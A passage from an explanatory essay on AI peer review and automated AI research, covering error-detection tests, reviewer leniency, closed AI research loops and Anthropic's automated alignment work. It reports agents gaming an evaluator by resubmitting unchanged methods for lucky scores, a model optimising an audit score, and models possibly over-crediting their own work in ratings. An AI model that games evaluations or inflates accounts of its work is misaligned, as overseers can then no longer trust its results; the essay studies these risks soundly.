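The same system did far worse on real errors. For papers that their authors had withdrawn, it identified the stated reason in only 16% of cases, or 26% under looser matching. This is probably partly because some of the stated reasons were vague, and because most of the papers came from mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. Planted errors are also probably easier to find. In an audit of 50 of the planted contradictions, human raters thought that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

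Other tests covered different fields and kinds of error. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 system on 783 altered papers.

| Test | Field | Planted errors | Found by the best system |
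|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | AI | 783 | 64% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 100 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 177 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 180 | 81% |

The figures look similar, but they depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Models found the errors in Litvak's first set so easily that he replaced it with a harder one. These rates don't estimate what share of a typical paper's errors an AI reviewer would find, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is.

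The number of errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Long, detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Access to the right sources can also help. In astrophysics, a system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 46.7% of the false citations, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Zubeldia and colleagues built that system, and it had no such lead on machine learning papers.

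A reviewer can find more errors by making more comments. In Litvak's test, the systems that caught more errors generally also commented more, and the best one made 512 comments on ten papers to catch 71 errors. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on unaltered copies and found rates below 10% for most systems.

Seven of Litvak's errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. One paper, for example, was missing its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, so readers can't rule out that they hid unfavourable results. A careful human reviewer might ask about this, but Litvak didn't test human reviewers on these papers.

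An AI system's final review can omit problems that the system detected earlier. In the AAAI-26 system, the stage that assessed significance detected 53% of the planted significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the final review. The system apparently lost some of them when it condensed its findings.

### Leniency and novelty

An editor also needs to know whether a paper's flaws are serious enough to reject it. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) links AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and more acceptances. ICML's randomised experiment found no comparable effect, perhaps because it allowed only limited AI help. At ICLR, another AI conference, the detector used in *The AI Review Lottery* flagged 176 of 18,575 reviews as AI-assisted in 2023, and 4,887 of 28,028 in 2024.

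Models that review by themselves can be extremely lenient. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compares reviews of 300 manuscripts and reports that human reviewers initially rejected 73%, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%. Each model therefore rejected six manuscripts, so it identified at most six of the about 220 that the human reviewers rejected.

King told Times Higher Education that AI removes the "sycophancy" of reviewers, authors and editors who try not to offend each other. The ophthalmology results suggest that AI reviewers can be lenient too, though a newer model, or one given stricter instructions, might well behave differently. Leniency is fairly easy to correct if a model ranks papers well, because an editor can take the top-ranked tenth and ignore the recommendations. But a model that can't recognise an important idea will get the ranking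 wrong as well.

Times Higher Education's *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed* argues that AI is well suited to judging whether research is new, because most research builds incrementally on earlier results. That is plausible for small advances, where a search can turn up close predecessors. But weak judgment of novelty and significance was the most common complaint about AI reviews at AAAI-26. Teo and colleagues found that their own system and GPT-5.1 concentrated on whether a paper's methods and results were valid, while human reviewers tended to criticise its novelty and clarity.

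This difference can be useful if a paper gets both kinds of review. It becomes a problem if AI reviews replace human ones, because a sound but pointless paper could then do better than an important one with a fixable flaw.

King and Worthington cite Fichtl and colleagues (2026), who found that overall quality scores can overstate the quality of AI reviews that are fluent but generic. For example, a request for more baselines or a larger sample fits almost any empirical paper. An editor could test whether a review is generic by showing it to an expert along with several papers on the same topic, and asking which one it was written about.

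### Could journals drop routine human reviews?

King and Worthington suggest that some journals could call in human reviewers only when necessary. The author would submit the paper with a review generated by the journal's official AI prompt and the author's response to that review. The editor would read these and perhaps run a second AI review with a private prompt.

AI reviews are attractive because human reviewing has serious problems. Journals have trouble finding reviewers, authors wait months, and two reviewers of the same paper often disagree. Paul Bloom, a psychologist who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that AI should be compared with the typical human reviewer, who is tired and unpaid. If human reviewers rarely notice planted flaws and a model costing less than a dollar catches most of them, insisting on human reviews may let more errors into print. King imagines a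 review process that takes a week and a half. Young researchers would probably benefit most, since they may need a publication to get their next job.

Opponents can accept all of this and still object. Turner thinks the Harvard results may justify giving AI more of the work of improving papers, but he wants an accountable person to decide what a field should read. King himself asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". A journal that replaced its human reviewers would also lose its main independent check on the AI, and so its way of noticing if the AI's judgments got worse.

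The case for adding an AI review to every paper is already strong, since it is cheap and catches errors that people miss. Removing human reviewers is much harder to justify. No study covered here has randomly assigned papers to AI-only review and followed what happened to them, and the tests with the clearest results in AI's favour are of advice and error detection rather than decisions.

### When authors can run the reviewer first

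Authors can use these tools on their own papers before submitting them to a journal. Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal, and Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies. He wrote that he wished he had done this before submitting.

In such cases, optimising for the reviewer improves the paper but makes the reviewer's later verdict less informative. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, and an AI reviewer always finds the same seven. The author fixes those and submits the paper. If the journal uses the same AI, the reviewer's report will list no errors, although three remain. A paper with no errors would get the same report, so the journal publishes better papers than before but can no longer use the reviewer to tell which ones still contain errors.

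This could soon happen in economics. Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have arranged to add assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, to their submission process. He paid about $50 per paper to use it himself, so authors could presumably use it before submitting.

A second review by a different model would restore some of the information. The best system in Litvak's test missed 29 of the 100 errors, and the other systems together found 22 of those. Running the same model several times found nothing new, so an editor who wants an independent check should probably change the model and not just the prompt. But authors can also use several models. The general-purpose models together found 91 of the errors, for a few dollars per paper. Human reviewers would then be most useful for finding what all the models tend to miss, such as undisclosed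 measures.

Authors can also raise a verdict without correcting anything. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites evidence that purely rhetorical changes affect AI review scores. If verdicts vary from run to run, an author can generate ten reviews and submit the most favorable one. A journal can prevent that by generating the official review itself, but it can't easily stop authors from testing different wordings privately.

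AI review may also change what authors study. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that when reviewers reward checks such as preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and replication, authors concentrate on displaying rigour and neglect better theory and exploratory work. These checks are good habits but don't suit every project. Even an AI that only lists the checks a paper has passed for human reviewers could have the same effect.

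Researchers have more reason to write for an AI reviewer if its scores affect their careers. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes an AI system that rated 57,455 biology preprints for originality and validity. Its developers want to help hiring and promotion committees, which usually ignore preprints. The scores correlated with the rank of the journals that later published the papers. But researchers had little reason to tailor those preprints to the system, so the correlation might weaken once the scores affected who got a job. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist who was not involved, thought the score might be an interesting proxy but advised against using it to evaluate careers.

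King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push papers towards the same conventional arguments. Human reviewers have orthodox tastes too, but their tastes differ. Suppose an unusual paper has a 30% chance of being accepted at any one journal. If the author tries three journals whose reviewers judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 66%. If all three use the same AI reviewer and it always gives the same verdict, the chance stays at 30%. Authors who can run that reviewer themselves may not write the paper if they expect it to be rejected.

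Journals could preserve some of this variety by using different models and instructions, and by letting editors overrule a negative AI review. Random human audits, like those suggested for AI-generated summaries, could help journals detect whether authors have learned to tailor their papers to the AI reviewer.

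## AI judgments of AI-made research

A human author who tests a draft on an AI reviewer can still ignore its advice. If the author is also an AI system, there may be no person to reject the advice. In such a system, one model proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Another scores the paper, and the score determines whether the system keeps it, builds on it or trains on it.

### Where people drop out

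In an ordinary research group, people check a project at several points, often without thinking of it as checking. A supervisor turns down a dull question. Someone looks at the raw data and notices that half the answers are blank. A co-author objects that the conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Reviewers read the manuscript, and later other researchers try to use the result and complain if they can't.

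In a closed research loop, a model chooses the question, so a dull question goes forward unless the AI reviewer gives it a low score. Only the agent that ran the experiment sees the raw data. The reviewer judges a manuscript that the same system wrote, so it relies on an agent's account of its own work. Other researchers can assess the paper only if someone releases it, and by then the system may have based several more papers on it.

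Some of these checks are already rare. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a loop that revises a paper five times. Before each revision, a fresh AI review tells the system what to improve, and the same reviewer separately scores every version. The system never sees the scoring reviews, but the two sets of reviews probably share blind spots. *AppliedScientist* acknowledges that a better AI scientist can't make the loop reliable if the reviewer keeps rewarding the wrong changes. It therefore first compared the reviewer's scores with those of human reviewers on 650 papers submitted to the ICLR conference.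 This is a sensible precaution, but it may not show how reliable the scores are for papers revised five times on the reviewer's advice, because the ICLR papers weren't written to please this reviewer.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Scientist, from Sakana AI. Its reviewer reads a finished manuscript, scores it as a conference reviewer would, and recommends accepting or rejecting it. In the first version, *The AI Scientist* (2024), GPT-4o wrote five reviews of each paper, with rounds of self-criticism, and the system combined them. On 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022, its decisions matched the conference's 70% of the time. The comparable figure for people was 73%.

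Most submissions are rejected, so a reviewer who rejected everything would also have a high raw accuracy. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer gets right, so rejecting everything scores 50%. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 69% for a newer AI reviewer, compared with 66% for people. The newer reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini and merges five independent reviews into one.

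The human figure comes from a different conference, NeurIPS 2021, where two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. It measures how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* calls the comparison inexact because the two figures are based on different papers.

Conference decisions are also a poor target for AI reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that about half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. An AI reviewer that matches such decisions has learned something about what committees like, which may include their habits as well as their standards.

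A more serious problem arises when the reviewer judges AI-written papers instead of human ones. Suppose it passes 69% of good papers and 31% of bad ones. If 30% of the papers at a conference are good, about half of those it passes will be good. But if an AI system writes 1,000 papers and only 20 are good, the reviewer will pass about 14 good papers and 304 bad ones. Only about 4% of the papers it passes will be good, even though its accuracy is the same. If the system then trained on those papers, it would learn mostly from bad research.

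*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes submitting fully automated manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' cooperation. Human reviewers gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 is a weak accept, and it ranked in the top 45% of submissions. That manuscript reports on a training technique for an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for processing sequences, and stresses how hard it was to get an improvement, which suited a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better".

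According to Kirgis and colleagues, the team submitted three manuscripts, and only this one met the threshold for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. If each manuscript had a 25% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in 58% of the time. The result shows that the system could write a paper that passed a workshop's review, but it is weak evidence of how often the system could do so. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many papers that are cheap to produce and report only the acceptances. This is the same selection problem as in the best-of-27 case, with conference reviewers in place of voters.

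### What the original authors thought

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried different judges. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's own authors to grade the result as a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a tabular model has changed in character. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, with $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and web access.

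The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, with little human help beyond fixing a bug in the harness. The authors were also impressed by the literature reviews and thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders objected mainly to the agents' judgment. Both agents tested good ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped the ideas when those tests failed. The agent working on data shifts tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could give an advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow.

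The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it flagged many of the faults that the human experts later raised. However, it listed the fatal ones among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Its verdicts were also milder than the experts', usually a weak reject. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance on early drafts, so a closed loop that stopped at the first favourable verdict would have kept one of those drafts.

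Kirgis and colleagues are rightly cautious about concluding that the stricter AI reviewer works and that developers should use it for selection. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Nobody can tell from these cases whether the stricter one would recognise a good paper.

Two cases also can't establish a success rate. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would fail both a quarter of the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they were publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

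The study is informative beyond its two failures because it records how the agents failed. Both gave up on their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of resources is an unlikely explanation. A rerun of the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness had many of the same faults, although that agent found a realistic dataset and spent its whole budget in just over two days. Stronger models released since then may well do better.

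### Automated researchers with a fixed target

Agents look much more capable when somebody else has decided what counts as success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a project at Anthropic in which agents tried to correct bad behaviour in small open models. They worked on ten failures:

- sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data)
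- power seeking, deception and reward hacking
- hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the target model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate evaluator. Agents could see and build on what the others had tried.

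The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half of the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. An ordinary average of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would still be 0.33. The agents thus could not make up for a failure on one benchmark by excelling at another.

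The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability. This check was fairly weak, since all ten reported methods passed even though instruction-following scores fell in every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

Each failure had one more benchmark, hidden from the agents. For deception, it came from a different dataset, and for power seeking, it was a set of unseen games from the same source. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test for the methods they chose. They used Petri, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented conversations to provoke bad behaviour and judged the replies. The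 chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every case and also worked on larger models.

These precautions address many of the objections to closed loops, and the results are good evidence of real improvement. People still played a large part. They chose the benchmarks and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. Almost everything after that was automatic. Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran the Petri audits and looked for cheating, so an error common to Claude models could get past several checks.

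The reviewers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One described this form of selection on noise as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience of AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the check on the model's general ability scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. A researcher who learned that an idea had damaged the model's general ability might have fixed it quickly.

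The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of 3 points, the best of 150 would look about 8 points better than it was, and the best of four only about 3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They think the experiment supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the most promising ones.

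In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, and the version Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself in this test, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment.

All of this work concerns failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. If agents did these tasks, their research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, and a company might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this danger, so their success doesn't show how to deal with it.

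### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research and development Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (AI has no part in a task) to AL5 (AI works without any person involved). At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and no area had reached AL5.

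According to Mint, Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. The company notes that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was judging how much Claude had done, probably in part from documents Claude had written.

Press accounts of the index don't mention any comparison with human ratings, but the February figure, which was below 1%, provides a small check. If the raters had wrongly counted 10% of other work as led by Claude, the index could hardly have been that low. A constant tendency to over-credit Claude therefore can't explain the rise.

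But if the raters tend to be generous in borderline cases, that could explain much of it. In August, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, so most tasks were close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4. Suppose that Claude truly led 10% of the work and collaborated on 80%, and that the raters mistook a fifth of the collaboration for leading. The index would then be 26%. In February there may have been far fewer borderline tasks to misjudge.

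The boundary is also hard to see in written records. A researcher who thinks about a problem for two days and then types one short instruction leaves the same record as one who types it without thinking. Anthropic could test the ratings by taking a random sample of tasks, asking the people who did them how much direction they gave, and having outsiders rate the same tasks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, which may soon make this test practical.

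Staff surveys also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on one, and wanted a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

Even if every rating in the index were correct, it would not measure how fast research is going or how good the work is. Claude could lead many routine tasks while people made the few decisions that mattered. METR looked at speed more directly in a later review, using internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain probably came from AI, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The range was wide, about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating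 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

This makes it much harder to dismiss the index as the result of generous raters. But METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, the tasks on which agents did well in Chen and colleagues' study. Anthropic also redacted parts of the report, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

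### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked far more strictly. An author, human or AI, writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The program rejects any proof with a gap, and fluent prose makes no difference. The false-pass rate for the formal statement is zero unless the checker has a bug or the author has slipped in an extra axiom, which a reader can look for.

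OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of its attempts at ten research problems is hard to establish without expert review. In October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement is true, but not that it says what someone meant to prove. Suppose a theorem is meant to cover certain numbers above 10, but the formal version accidentally requires them to be below 10 as well. No number meets both conditions, so the checker will accept any conclusion about such numbers. The formal language itself can cause less obvious errors. In Lean's standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, so a formula that doesn't exclude zero may mean something its author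 never intended.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a theorem may take a few lines and its proof a hundred pages. It can still be hard in fields where the statement relies on long chains of definitions. The comparison also needs some independence. OpenAI had released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier set of ten results, in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the same model then formalised them. If the model had misunderstood a problem, it might have put the same misunderstanding into the formal version.

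Checking a formal proof does not show whether the result is new. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results in the August set used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This contradicted OpenAI's claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The mathematicians had to know the literature to recognize the borrowed ideas.

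Selecting the best result from many attempts is much less misleading for proofs than for noisy scores, because a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first. The number of attempts still matters for judging how capable the model is. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

A checker also can't show whether a theorem matters, since it accepts any correct proof, even one of 2 + 2 = 4. This was not much of a problem in August, because the ten results concerned long-standing open problems that mathematicians already cared about. But a system that chose its own theorems and was rewarded for each correct proof could keep producing trivial ones. Mathematicians would need a long time to decide which of 722 manuscripts deserve attention, so there will be pressure to let an AI reviewer choose. The proofs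 would still be sound, but the choice would depend on the same kind of judgment that the AI Scientist's reviewer makes.
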